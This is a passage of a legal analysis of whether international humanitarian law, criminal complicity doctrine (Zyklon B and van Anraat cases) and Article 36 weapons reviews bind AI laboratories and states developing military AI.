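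She also points to rules that more directly cover the period before a weapon is used, including the weapons review during a weapon's "study" and "development", the treaties that ban particular weapons, and the duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. Her view has some support from governments. In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed the principle that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems, including the "potential development and use" of lethal autonomous ones. The parties decide by consensus, so Russia and the United States had to accept that wording.

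Afina cites the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as a treaty that bans both development and use, but its text forbids only use and transfer. The error doesn't undermine her wider argument, since she also cites the cluster munitions convention, which does ban development.

Her reasoning from use back to design is persuasive, within limits. If a state intends to use a targeting tool, and the tool can be lawful only if engineers build it in a certain way, the state should make sure they do. But the state can also comply by not using a bad tool. The rule of distinction forbids attacking with a tool that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, but it does not forbid writing poor software. For a ministry determined to have the tool, the rule still amounts in practice to a duty to design it well.

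International humanitarian law does not restrict development at a civilian laboratory, because any argument that it does has to start from someone's plan to use a tool in war. Afina's thesis covers only AI developed for military targeting, including intelligence and decision-support software as well as weapons. She says it rests on the law as it is and does not propose what the law should become. She cites civilian frontier models as a source of ideas for the military, pointing to the safety work around the UK's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies discussed testing advanced models before release. She does not claim there that humanitarian law governs the work of civilian laboratories.

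### What the General Assembly affirmed

Resolution 79/239, which Coco cites, is the other main support for applying the law to development. It lists stages from "pre-design" through design, development and testing to sale, use and decommissioning. The General Assembly had already adopted several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI, but it first took up military uses in 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

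The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies to "matters governed by it" that occur at any stage of the life cycle of AI in the military domain. This is hard to dispute because it leaves open which matters the law governs. Any rule of humanitarian law that covers some part of development applies there, but the resolution does not supply a rule where none exists.

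The preamble also says that the resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Once a ministry has built a commercial model into a targeting tool, however, the tool is plainly military, and a critic could argue that its life cycle includes the original training run. This is a fair reading of "life cycle", and it might give the ministry a reason to ask how the laboratory trained the model. But the critic would still have to name a rule that governed the training when it took place, and the phrase "matters governed by it" means that the rule would have to come from the treaties.

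General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. They can be evidence of customary law if states support them widely enough and treat their contents as law, but support for this series has weakened among the states whose support matters most. UN Press recorded only North Korea and Russia as voting against the 2024 text in committee. The Assembly adopted the follow-up, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025, and UN Press listed the opponents as the United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi.

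Resolution 80/58 mainly set up a meeting. The paragraphs that UNODA quotes in its notice provide for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to governments, companies and academics, and for a factual summary to the Assembly's disarmament committee. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend the meeting in June 2026. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the participants broadly agreed that further talks would be useful but reached no other consensus.

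GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis from a security policy centre in Geneva, suggests that the exchanges could become a more permanent forum, but notes that the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. The separate talks on autonomous weapons also ended in November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

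Campaigners at the June meeting did not ask for control of civilian research either. Human Rights Watch asked for a moratorium on *use*, under which armed forces would stop basing targeting decisions on any kind of AI until safeguards were in place. It notes in its briefing that some suppliers never designed their products for military use, and it describes the control of dual-use systems as a complex regulatory question. A moratorium on use sensibly avoids that question because it would stop officers from relying on a commercial model for targeting, whether or not the model counts as a weapon. Developers could still train new models.

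Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that human rights law applies in peace and in war, and to the development of AI as well as its use. Relying on human rights law instead of humanitarian law would avoid the problem of when the law applies, but it raises its own difficulties over what states must require of companies.

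Some newer UN work does address developers directly. In October 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, began consulting defence technology companies, software developers and investors on a framework for responsible behaviour. Its director, Robin Geiss, made the same point as Afina, that companies' decisions on design and development determine whether military AI can operate in line with international law. But ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) quotes him as promising "practical, voluntary guidelines", so a company would not break the law by ignoring them.

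On 25 November 2026 a different UN committee approved a draft resolution on governing civilian AI, with 79 states in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining. The United States and the European Union had objected to the text. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft concerns non-military uses and would confirm the UN's role in getting governments to discuss them. A laboratory training a general-purpose model fits more naturally under this draft than under resolution 79/239, and the draft provides for discussion between governments rather than a rule of humanitarian law.

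## Does it bind AI companies and the people who work for them?

The third limit on humanitarian law is that it binds states and the other parties to a conflict but not companies. The simplest argument for this is that only states can join the Geneva Conventions, so no AI company has agreed to obey them. The limit is well supported for companies themselves but weaker for the people who run and work for them, because a civilian who knowingly helps an army commit a war crime can be guilty of one too. Courts have convicted businessmen on this basis for selling products that also had ordinary civilian uses.

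### Who owes the duties

States have most of the duties under IHL and are responsible for what their armed forces and other agencies do. Organised armed groups also have duties. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions binds "each Party to the conflict", which in a civil war includes rebels, even though they have not signed the conventions. IHL reaches individuals, including civilians, mainly through war crimes, and only if their conduct has a nexus to an armed conflict.

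The ICRC produced the brochure *Private Businesses and Armed Conflict* with the Australian and French Red Cross after businesses and others kept asking why, when and how international humanitarian law concerned them. It is mainly for company lawyers and compliance staff. The ICRC's introduction to it, *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024), warns that even a firm committed to human rights may not know that a special body of law applies in war. In the Red Cross's view, the law protects a company's employees and property as civilian, and obliges managers and staff whose work is closely linked to a conflict not to violate it. Most of what an AI laboratory does is not closely linked to a conflict, so that obligation does not cover it.

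The law also affects employees' own safety. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and an engineer in an operations room adjusting a targeting tool for that night's strikes may be doing so. The ICRC's 2009 guidance generally does not count designing or manufacturing weapons as direct participation, and training a general-purpose model is even further from the fighting.

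Other documents ask more of companies but do not bind them. The UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights and the OECD's 2023 guidelines for multinational companies both call on businesses to respect humanitarian law in armed conflict. The Montreux Document, which almost 60 states support, concerns private military and security companies. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) suggests that, on a wide reading, the Montreux Document might cover the supplier of a language model that underlies a military system such as Maven. But the document recognises only that such companies must obey the rules domestic law imposes on them, so the supplier would still need to find out what its own government requires.

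### No duty to build lawful products

Aurel Sari and Geraint Evans, of the University of Exeter, write about British defence, where the gap between the state's duties and industry's is especially clear. The Ministry of Defence may use an AI system only in ways that comply with IHL, but the company that designs the system has no duty to make compliance possible. If the company spent years on a targeting tool that no army could lawfully use, it would waste its investors' money but would not break IHL.

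Britain accepts a duty to ensure that people and firms in its jurisdiction respect the Geneva Conventions, but Sari and Evans think this does not oblige it to stop companies from developing AI systems that could not be used lawfully. Unless a disarmament treaty forbids it, Britain may itself design and own such a system, and the required weapons review covers only whether using the system would be lawful. If a state has no duty to develop only compliant systems, it can hardly have a duty to make companies do so. The argument is convincing about design and possession, but it leaves open what a state must do once it expects a company's customer to break the law.

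Britain imposes some duties through domestic law. Companies may need a licence to export military AI, and the government must refuse one if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the product to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL. The Geneva Conventions Act 1957 makes it a crime for anyone, in Britain or abroad, to commit a grave breach of the Conventions, or to aid, abet or procure one. These rules concern the use of a system and set no requirements for its design.

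This matters more as private companies take over the early stages of military development. Traditionally, the ministry decides what it needs and asks industry to build it, but defence start-ups such as Helsing and Anduril often raise private money, build a product and then look for a military buyer. By the time a government lawyer examines the product, a legal problem may be expensive to fix, and the ministry may be tempted to buy it anyway. Most British AI firms are small, and many have no in-house lawyer, let alone one who knows the law of targeting.

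The ministry has given developers little help with the law. Its main guidance on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on the law, and it tells developers to get their own legal advice. Sari and Evans argue that a company cannot decide on the government's behalf what the law requires of Britain. They want the ministry to settle its own position on the law, turn it into detailed technical requirements and discuss these with companies early.

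Commercial pressure could partly substitute for a legal duty, because customers will not buy a product they cannot lawfully use. Palantir already accepts a responsibility to ensure that its customers' obligations under humanitarian law have "informed" its products, although Sari and Evans observe that this may commit the company to less than compliance. The pressure is weaker on a laboratory that sells mostly to offices and the public. If an army rejects its model, the laboratory loses one customer and has little reason to retrain the model it sells to everyone else.

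### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state cannot escape its duties by hiring a company to do the work. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out when a state is responsible for what private people and firms do. Article 5 of its rules on state responsibility covers anyone the state's law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", when they act in that capacity. This would include a private firm legally authorised to run a prison camp. It ordinarily would not cover a software supplier, even one whose only customer is the government, because writing and selling software is not a governmental power.

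Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice set a high threshold for control. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court held that this did not make their abuses American acts, because the United States did not have effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. Buying a chatbot subscription gives a state even less control over the chatbot's developer, so it does not meet the test either.

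Instructions are the more likely basis for attributing an AI company's conduct to a state. Suppose a company runs an AI platform for a defence ministry, and its engineers change the settings every evening on an officer's instructions. Sari and Evans think a supplier's acts are attributable to the ministry to the extent that the supplier acts under the ministry's instructions, direction or control. The ministry must then make sure those acts comply with humanitarian law. Work the company did for other customers, or before it signed the contract, does not become the state's conduct when the company later sells to the state.

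Attribution does little to regulate an AI company, because it makes the state responsible for the company's act without giving the company any duties of its own. The state is also responsible only if the act breaks a rule that binds the state. If a government ordered a company to train a general-purpose model and supervised every step, the training could well count as the government's own conduct. It would still not violate IHL, because no rule of IHL forbids a government to train such a model.

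### Bruno Tesch and the supply of Zyklon B

Criminal complicity is a more serious exception, because it applies to the supplier personally. Bruno Tesch owned a firm in Hamburg that distributed Zyklon B, a gas for killing vermin that was used in wartime mainly against lice. The SS, one of the firm's customers, used it to murder people in concentration camps.

In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's senior technician, Joachim Drosihn, for supplying the gas while knowing what it was used for. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the UN War Crimes Commission's account of the trial, the firm was the exclusive agent for the gas east of the Elbe. Auschwitz was its second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and the prosecution said deliveries to the camp reached nearly two tons a month in early 1944.

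Tesch's lawyer argued, as an AI company would today, that supplying a means of killing was a war crime only if its necessary purpose was to kill human beings. Zyklon B, he said, had legitimate uses. If that were the law, Tesch's knowledge would have been irrelevant. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, instead told its members they had to be sure that someone had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused had known it was for killing people.

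Some of the evidence that Tesch knew came from his staff. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders. The leaders had complained that burying the Jews they shot was unhygienic and proposed to use prussic acid. According to Sehm, Tesch suggested the method his firm used on vermin and undertook to train SS men in it. Sehm had made a note of the report but burned it the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer testified that Tesch had told her about the gassing of people and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it. The judge advocate thought the real strength of the prosecution's case was the more general argument that a man like Tesch must have known "every little thing about his business".

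There was no direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew. But he ran the firm while Tesch travelled, for as many as 200 days a year, and had access to its books and Tesch's travel reports, so the prosecution argued that he must have known what Tesch knew. The judge advocate asked the court whether a man who earned a commission on profits would have kept watching the figures for a less profitable part of the business. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and both were hanged. It acquitted Drosihn after the judge advocate had asked whether he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries, because if he could not, even full knowledge would not make him guilty.

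The account gives no reasons for the verdicts, so it is hard to say how much the court relied on Sehm and how much on the size of the deliveries. But the convictions are hard to reconcile with the defence's argument about legitimate uses. The War Crimes Commission concluded more broadly that the laws of war apply to "anybody who is in a position to assist in their violation".

### The same gas at the IG Farben trial

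Two years later the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, an American court, acquitted the businessmen accused of supplying the same product. The tribunal was trying the leading managers of IG Farben, the company where Schrader had discovered tabun. Farben owned 42.5 percent of Degesch, the firm that marketed Zyklon B. Three of the managers, Wilhelm Mann, Heinrich Hoerlein and Carl Wurster, had sat on Degesch's board, with Mann as chairman.

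The judges accepted that Degesch had supplied large quantities of the gas to the SS, which used it for mass murder, but not that the board members knew about the murders. The board met infrequently and received uninformative reports, while a manager named Gerhard Peters ran the business. Peters testified that an SS man, Gerstein, had told him about the extermination programme in the summer of 1943 after swearing him to secrecy on pain of death. He insisted he had kept the secret from the defendants.

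The prosecution could still point to the quantity of gas and the addresses on the shipments. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal held that neither was enough, since anyone confining large numbers of displaced people in crowded, dirty quarters would need insecticide, and it acquitted the defendants on the gas charge. Thirteen of the 23 men who stood trial to the end were convicted on other charges, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

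Tesch's conviction can be reconciled with these acquittals, because former employees testified about what Tesch learned and nobody did so about Mann, Hoerlein or Wurster. Weinbacher's conviction is harder to reconcile with them, because the British court relied on the kind of inference that the American judges later treated with much more caution. A prosecutor today could not safely assume that usage figures alone would prove what an AI company's executives knew.

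The Farben acquittals also suggest that boards have an incentive to stay ignorant, because a board that receives uninformative reports is harder to convict than one that asks good questions. Many legal systems reduce this incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor must then prove that the ignorance was deliberate. Secrecy may make this harder to prove in military AI, because a supplier's staff may lack clearance to see what their software helped to hit.

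### Frans van Anraat and Iraq's mustard gas

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make ink and mustard gas. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) records that he bought more than 1,100 tonnes in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and supplied it through companies in several countries. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against its own Kurdish population. By 1985, Iraq depended entirely on van Anraat for new supplies of the chemical.

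Van Anraat admitted in a 2003 magazine interview that he had supplied the chemicals, but said he had not known that they were going to Iraq or would become poison gas (Los Angeles Times, 2005). The Dutch courts did not believe him. According to the Supreme Court of The Netherlands in *Conviction Van A. for supplying mustard gas to Saddam Hussein* (2009), the appeal court found that from 1986 at the latest, he knew that Iraq was turning his chemical into poison gas and would use the gas in its long-running war with Iran.

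According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, Dutch law required only that Van Anraat's help had promoted the crime or made it easier, not that it was indispensable. The appeal court sentenced him to 17 years in prison for complicity in war crimes, which the Supreme Court reduced to 16 and a half because the proceedings had taken too long. In 2013 a civil court also ordered him to pay 25,000 euros to each of 16 victims, according to *Dutch businessman Van Anraat sentenced to pay Euro 25.000,00 in damages* (2013), a notice from the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

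The courts acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide, even though the charge involved the same chemical and many of the same victims. The prosecution had proved that he knew Iraq would use poison gas, but not that he knew Iraq intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. An accomplice must therefore know about the specific crime charged, not just that a customer is violent or dishonest.

When it sentenced van Anraat, the appeal court warned that people and companies trading internationally in weapons or their raw materials could find themselves involved in the most serious crimes if they did not exercise "increased vigilance". That is sensible advice for an AI company with military customers, but the conviction rested on what van Anraat knew.

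### Knowledge or purpose

Customary law takes much the same approach as the Tesch trial. In the Furundžija case of 1998, the Yugoslavia tribunal drew on the post-war cases, including Tesch's, to define aiding and abetting. The helper's assistance must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper must know that it assists the crime, but need not want the crime to happen. Greed is therefore no defence. The Dutch appeal court said van Anraat was "driven by naked greed", according to press reports quoted in Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (2007).

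In 2013 the tribunal's appeal judges seemed to require more. They acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had sent support to the Bosnian Serb army, because he had not specifically directed the aid towards that army's crimes. This requirement would have protected almost anyone who supplied an army that fought both lawfully and unlawfully. A year later, in the Šainović case, a differently composed appeal panel rejected it as contrary to customary law. In a court that follows Šainović, prosecutors have to prove knowledge and a substantial effect, but not specific direction.

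The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, words this differently. Article 25(3)(c) applies to a person who aids a crime, including by providing the means, "for the purpose of facilitating" it. In a 2016 judgment on bribed witnesses, the court's trial judges held that the helper must have aimed to facilitate the offence and that knowledge alone was not enough. On that reading, van Anraat would have had a better defence, because he could have argued that he aimed only to get paid. A prosecutor would reply that a man who keeps delivering the essential ingredient for mustard gas after learning what it is for has adopted the customer's purpose.

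Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court can also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. Some suppliers who are indifferent to the crime could therefore be liable even if they fall outside the stricter wording on aiding. The court can try only individuals, so it could not try the company itself, but some countries allow companies to be prosecuted for international crimes. In January 2024 France's highest court let a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity stand against the cement maker Lafarge over its conduct in Syria.

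Dutch law sets a lower threshold than either standard. An accomplice can meet it by knowingly accepting a reasonable chance that the crime would follow. The Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch considered this kind of conditional intent in *Kouwenhoven* (2017), when it tried a Dutch businessman over support for Charles Taylor's government in Liberia. A supplier could therefore have a defence at the International Criminal Court and still be at serious risk in the Netherlands.

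### Three ways to supply a model

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model for anyone to download. An army it has never dealt with builds a targeting tool on the model and deliberately attacks civilians with it. The laboratory's staff knew that some users would do harm, but they did not know about this army or its plans. They would almost certainly not be accomplices under customary law, and even more clearly not under the purpose standard.

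Customary law does not require the helper to know the exact crime. In Furundžija the tribunal thought it enough for the helper to know that one of several crimes would probably occur, if one of them then did. With enough downloads, some crime is close to certain, so a prosecutor could argue that an AI developer knows enough to be liable. But the same reasoning would make map publishers and pickup truck makers liable for war crimes. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in a civil terrorism case in 2023, holding that Twitter had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by offering its usual service to everyone and failing to remove the group's supporters.

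Learning about the attacks later does not make the laboratory's earlier release a crime, and the laboratory cannot take back copies that other people have downloaded. It could decline to give the army updates or technical support, and this choice would begin to matter legally because the laboratory would be dealing with a customer whose crimes it knew about.

A laboratory that sells an army ordinary access to its model knows who the customer is and can usually cut it off. Van Anraat knew about the crime once he knew that Iraq would use mustard gas in war, because that use was already unlawful. But most of what armies want from a language model is lawful, so to be complicit, the seller has to know that the army is committing crimes and that the model is helping it do so.

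Suppose the laboratory's executives read credible reports that the army is deliberately bombing civilians, and they renew the contract anyway. If the army uses the model only to write personnel reports, the model probably has no substantial effect on the bombing. But if the executives know that officers are using it to select the civilian targets, "ordinary access" is a poor description of what they are selling. They would then face a real risk of criminal liability under customary law, even though they had never modified the model. At the International Criminal Court, they could still argue that they aimed only to keep a customer, and the prosecution might have to rely on the rule about contributing to a group's crime.

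The clearest case for liability is a company that adapts its model for a military unit's targeting, knowing that the unit has been carrying out unlawful strikes and intends to continue. Its engineers train the model on the unit's drone footage, connect it to the unit's databases and correct it when it misses targets. If the unit then uses the tool in another criminal strike, the company has provided the means, and the people who approved or did the work knew what the tool was for. That should meet the knowledge standard. It could also meet the purpose standard, since engineers who tailor a tool to a criminal operation would struggle to deny that facilitating the operation was part of their aim.

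Drosihn's acquittal would not necessarily protect a junior engineer at that company. Drosihn had no evident role in supplying the gas to Auschwitz, so the judge advocate asked whether he could have stopped others from supplying it. An engineer who builds the targeting tool contributes directly to the crime, even if she has no say over the contract.

Even this company's staff are accomplices only if someone commits a crime. Under Additional Protocol I, an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Sari and Evans point out that an honest and reasonable mistake about the expected harm does not break the rule on proportionality, so a badly trained model could cause deaths without anyone committing a war crime that the engineers could have aided. A commander who trusts the tool carelessly may violate the duty to take precautions,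 which makes his state responsible, but carelessness is usually not a war crime. Complicity is therefore poorly suited to defective AI, although defects are people's main worry about using AI in war.

### Why ordinary research falls outside

Complicity seldom applies to research because it depends on someone else's crime. The prosecution has to identify that crime, show that the accused's assistance had a substantial effect on it, and prove what the accused knew when giving it. When a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, there is usually no crime to identify, because the army that will misuse the model may not yet be a customer and the war may not have started.

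Zyklon B illustrates the point. Walter Heerdt invented it, and it was widely used as an insecticide long before the war. He appeared at the IG Farben trial as a witness. Tesch could not have sold Zyklon B if Heerdt had not invented it, but under criminal law, inventing an insecticide did not count as helping the SS commit murder. Tesch became an accomplice because he continued to supply it after he learned what the SS was doing.

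For people worried about powerful AI, this is a serious weakness. A court can punish an executive after an atrocity, and the threat of punishment may deter others, but nobody can use the law of complicity to stop a dangerous training run because of what the model might later do. Lubin similarly criticizes humanitarian and criminal law in general for reacting to violations instead of preventing them when prevention would be easiest.

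The restriction makes sense, though, because criminal punishment requires personal guilt, and a researcher cannot prevent crimes by strangers she has no way of identifying. A legislature that wants safer research can require tests or licences, or limit sales, without convicting anyone of war crimes.

But calling the work research is not a defence. If an SS officer had asked Tesch's firm to find the most effective concentration for killing people, the firm would have assisted murder by running the experiments. A laboratory would likewise assist a crime if it trained a model to help a particular army continue attacks that the laboratory knew were criminal, and the army then used the model for those attacks.

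## What must states review under the rule on new weapons?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the rule of humanitarian law most likely to cover AI development, because it applies in peacetime and explicitly mentions development. A state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty falls on the state, so a laboratory training a general-purpose model has no obligation under it. But if the state had to review everything that laboratories on its territory develop, it would need access to their models and might have to compel them to cooperate.

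The rule dates from a period when governments were discussing bans on particular weapons and nobody was monitoring what armies developed next. McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, explains that a state could avoid a ban by developing a weapon with different capabilities. According to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), some governments proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support. States agreed to review their own weapons instead. The experts who prepared the negotiations were already discussing the "automation of the battlefield", so applying Article 36 to AI stays fairly close to its original concerns.

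### From study to adoption

In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the ICRC, Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) take the words "study, development, acquisition or adoption" in Article 36 to cover every stage of procurement, from the first idea for a weapon through prototypes and testing to purchase. A state must review the weapons it buys ready-made as well as those it builds, including those it builds for export. A buyer cannot simply accept the opinion of the manufacturer or another government that a weapon is lawful. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, adds that the review of an early idea can be fairly light but should become more thorough once there is a design to examine.

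McClelland, who reviewed land equipment for the British armed forces, gives a more practical account of procurement. The process starts when the military identifies something it wants to do but can't with its present equipment. Officials develop a concept, test it and decide at fixed points whether to keep paying for it. Legal advice given after one of these decisions may have little effect, so McClelland wants lawyers involved at each one. He also wants regular reminders for project managers, who change jobs every two or three years and may not know they need a lawyer.

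Little of this has an equivalent in a civilian laboratory. A company trains its next model because it expects customers to pay for it, not to fill a gap in a military's capabilities, so no official has a reason to contact the reviewer.

**New** means new to the state concerned. A missile that another army has fired for twenty years is new to the army that buys it second-hand. A weapon already in service when a state joined the Protocol is not new, but it can become new if the army alters it. Buchan argues that the change must be material. Software that defends an army's own network needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into theirs, but a drone that has only been made lighter to save fuel does not. He concludes that states need not review AI systems continuously, whereas Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. The difference matters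 for commercial models because suppliers keep updating them. New law can also make a review necessary, as when a state joins a treaty that affects a weapon it already owns.

### Weapon, means or method of warfare

The Protocol does not define any of these terms. "Weapon" is the least disputed, since lawyers broadly agree that it covers instruments for attacking people or objects. Some states include software that disables a computer network or deletes data without physically damaging anything. Many also review whole weapon systems, which can include sensors and software. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would examine a targeting sensor as part of the missile system it belongs to. Buchan treats Israel's entire Iron Dome system as a weapon because it identifies an incoming rocket, predicts where the rocket will land and fires an interceptor in one unbroken sequence.

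"Means of warfare" matters more for AI. Older writers often treated the phrase as another name for weapons. McClelland extended it to equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force", such as a mine-clearance vehicle that lets an army advance. Later writers have adopted this as the definition of "means", although McClelland thought "means" and "methods" could be read together.

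He also saw that the definition would be hard to apply to communications systems, which were beginning to analyse information as well as carry it. A reviewer has to know how such a system works and how the military intends to use it. On this approach, a language model that summarises an army's catering contracts is not a means of warfare, but the same model could become part of one if it summarised intercepted messages for officers choosing targets.

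A method of warfare is the way an army uses a weapon or other means. Buchan limits the term to general patterns of use, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones, and leaves out the tactics of soldiers in the field. Lawyers disagree about how much of an army's internal guidance counts as a method of warfare. Lawand and colleagues include rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force, but McClelland excludes them because commanders write them for particular operations that a reviewer cannot anticipate. The disagreement affects AI tools because much of the danger in a program that recommends targets depends on how long an officer has to check each recommendation.

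### Lavender, Gospel and the systems that advise

Buchan tests the definition of means on three systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas, relying on press and Human Rights Watch accounts. Lavender combines data from multiple sources and marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior members. Gospel does similar work for buildings and other structures. Analysts check the suggestions, senior intelligence officers choose the targets, and other officers plan the strikes. A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracks people to their homes, where they are easier to hit than in a tunnel or bunker.

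He concludes that all three are means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions, because they help an army find people and objects to attack. He would exclude software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, so Article 36 does not oblige it to review them, but his reasoning would apply to a party that bought similar systems.

The line he draws is less clear than his examples suggest. He takes it from researchers who would require a review of any surveillance system that collects and processes information used in targeting. But artillery officers also use maps for targeting, and a mapping program that highlighted buildings with unusual traffic at night would do a little of what Gospel does.

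Klonowska (2022), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes four criteria for deciding what states should review. One is whether software interprets and filters information into something an officer can act on, or merely displays it, as a video feed does. The others are whether the item or its intended use could break international law, whether it is integral to critical military decisions, and whether the state intends to use it in hostilities. In her chapter *Article 36* (2022), Klonowska words the criteria slightly differently and calls for a review when an item meets all four.

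She includes advisory software because people tend to defer to it. She imagines a facial recognition program that misidentifies some women and recommends targets to drone operators. Like the officers supervising Emberstrike, the operators may come to trust the program too much, especially once they have lost the habit of identifying people themselves. An army that reviewed the drone's missile but not the program would miss this problem.

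Her compliance criterion is the weakest of the four as a threshold, because a lawyer may have to do much of the review to find out whether using the item could break the law. States could deal with this through a quick preliminary check. Goussac and Liivoja favour an approach that avoids much of the argument over definitions. A state would look at what an AI system does, ask whether international law regulates any of those functions, and check whether its forces could use the system within the relevant rules. This is sensible policy, but a government that does not want to review a system can still argue that the treaty covers only weapons, means and methods of warfare.

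The United States uses a narrower category. According to Buchan, it reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 army regulation limits the components of a weapon system to those with a "direct injuring or damaging effect". A program that gives an officer a list of suspects would probably not qualify, because it injures nobody directly. Software that steers a missile to its target is more likely to qualify. Under this approach, the Maven platform that US forces reportedly used in Iran might not need a weapons review, although military lawyers could still advise on the strikes.

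Klonowska's reading most favours critics who want Article 36 to cover commercial AI, since she expressly includes dual-use technology that begins as a civilian algorithm. But she would require a review only if a state intended to use the technology in hostilities. In her facial recognition example, this happens when somebody connects the algorithm to a drone's camera and a military database of suspects. A company may have trained the algorithm years earlier to unlock phones.

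### Normal use and misuse

The reviewer has to decide whether using a weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". A weapon that no army could use lawfully fails the review. Far more often, some uses are lawful and others are not, and the reviewer can attach conditions. Buchan describes an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly at high speed in rain. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist for keeping the vehicle out of conditions in which it cannot tell them apart. For Where's Daddy?, he says the reviewer should warn commanders that strikes on homes carry a high risk of excessive civilian harm, and require a careful estimate of that harm before each strike.

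The reviewer applies all the international law that binds the state, which can include human rights and environmental law as well as humanitarian law. Whether the Martens Clause adds a separate standard is disputed. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, argue that reviewers also need to test AI systems used in targeting against the rules on targeting, which reviewers of conventional weapons could largely leave to the commander in the field. The reviewer of a rifle has less reason to ask how well it distinguishes civilians from fighters, because a rifle does not suggest targets.

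The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol limits this task, and the limit is especially important for AI. As Lawand and colleagues quote it, a state has to consider only the "normal or expected use" of a weapon. It need not foresee every possible misuse, because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. Otherwise an army could hardly approve a rifle, since a soldier could always use it to shoot a prisoner.

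A rifle's normal use is fairly obvious, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of them unrelated to war, and no normal military use until a ministry gives it one. The reviewer can stop almost at once if a ministry wants the model for personnel reports, but has a great deal to examine if another department wants the same model to rank targets. The model can therefore pass or fail a weapons review only for a particular military use.

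This standard also leaves out much of what worries people about advanced AI. A reviewer considering a model for targeting would not have to investigate whether a criminal could use it to shut down a power station, or an amateur could use it to make a pathogen, because those would be misuse. Malfunctions and unpredictable behaviour do belong in the review. If the model reports a weapons store that does not exist while doing the job the ministry gave it, the error occurs in normal use. Buchan thinks technical experts would have to satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, and that if they could not, the reviewer might have to impose strict limits or refuse to approve it.

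### A product for the open market

Suppose a company uses its own money to develop a drone that finds and attacks vehicles, and plans to sell it to any government that can legally buy it. The company's home state hasn't ordered the drone and may never want one. Whether that state must review the drone is the decisive question for AI laboratories, because most of them also develop products before any ministry asks for them.

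Buchan argues that Article 36 requires a state to review a company's drone only if the state itself studies it. The company's own research does not trigger the duty, even when the product is plainly a weapon. The state begins to study the product when it scrutinises it to meet a national or international legal obligation, or when it considers buying it, so the duty arises before a contract exists.

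On his reading, a state must review an AI system only if the state is studying it and it is a weapon, means or method of warfare. Governments study civilian AI in several ways, but the second condition is harder to meet.

**State-funded research** can count as the state's own study. Buchan includes work to develop new weapons that a government commissions from a company or pays a university to do. A defence ministry's grant for a program that recognises tanks would qualify. If a science ministry gave a laboratory computing time to train a model for hospitals and schools, it would be supporting research, but not research into a weapon.

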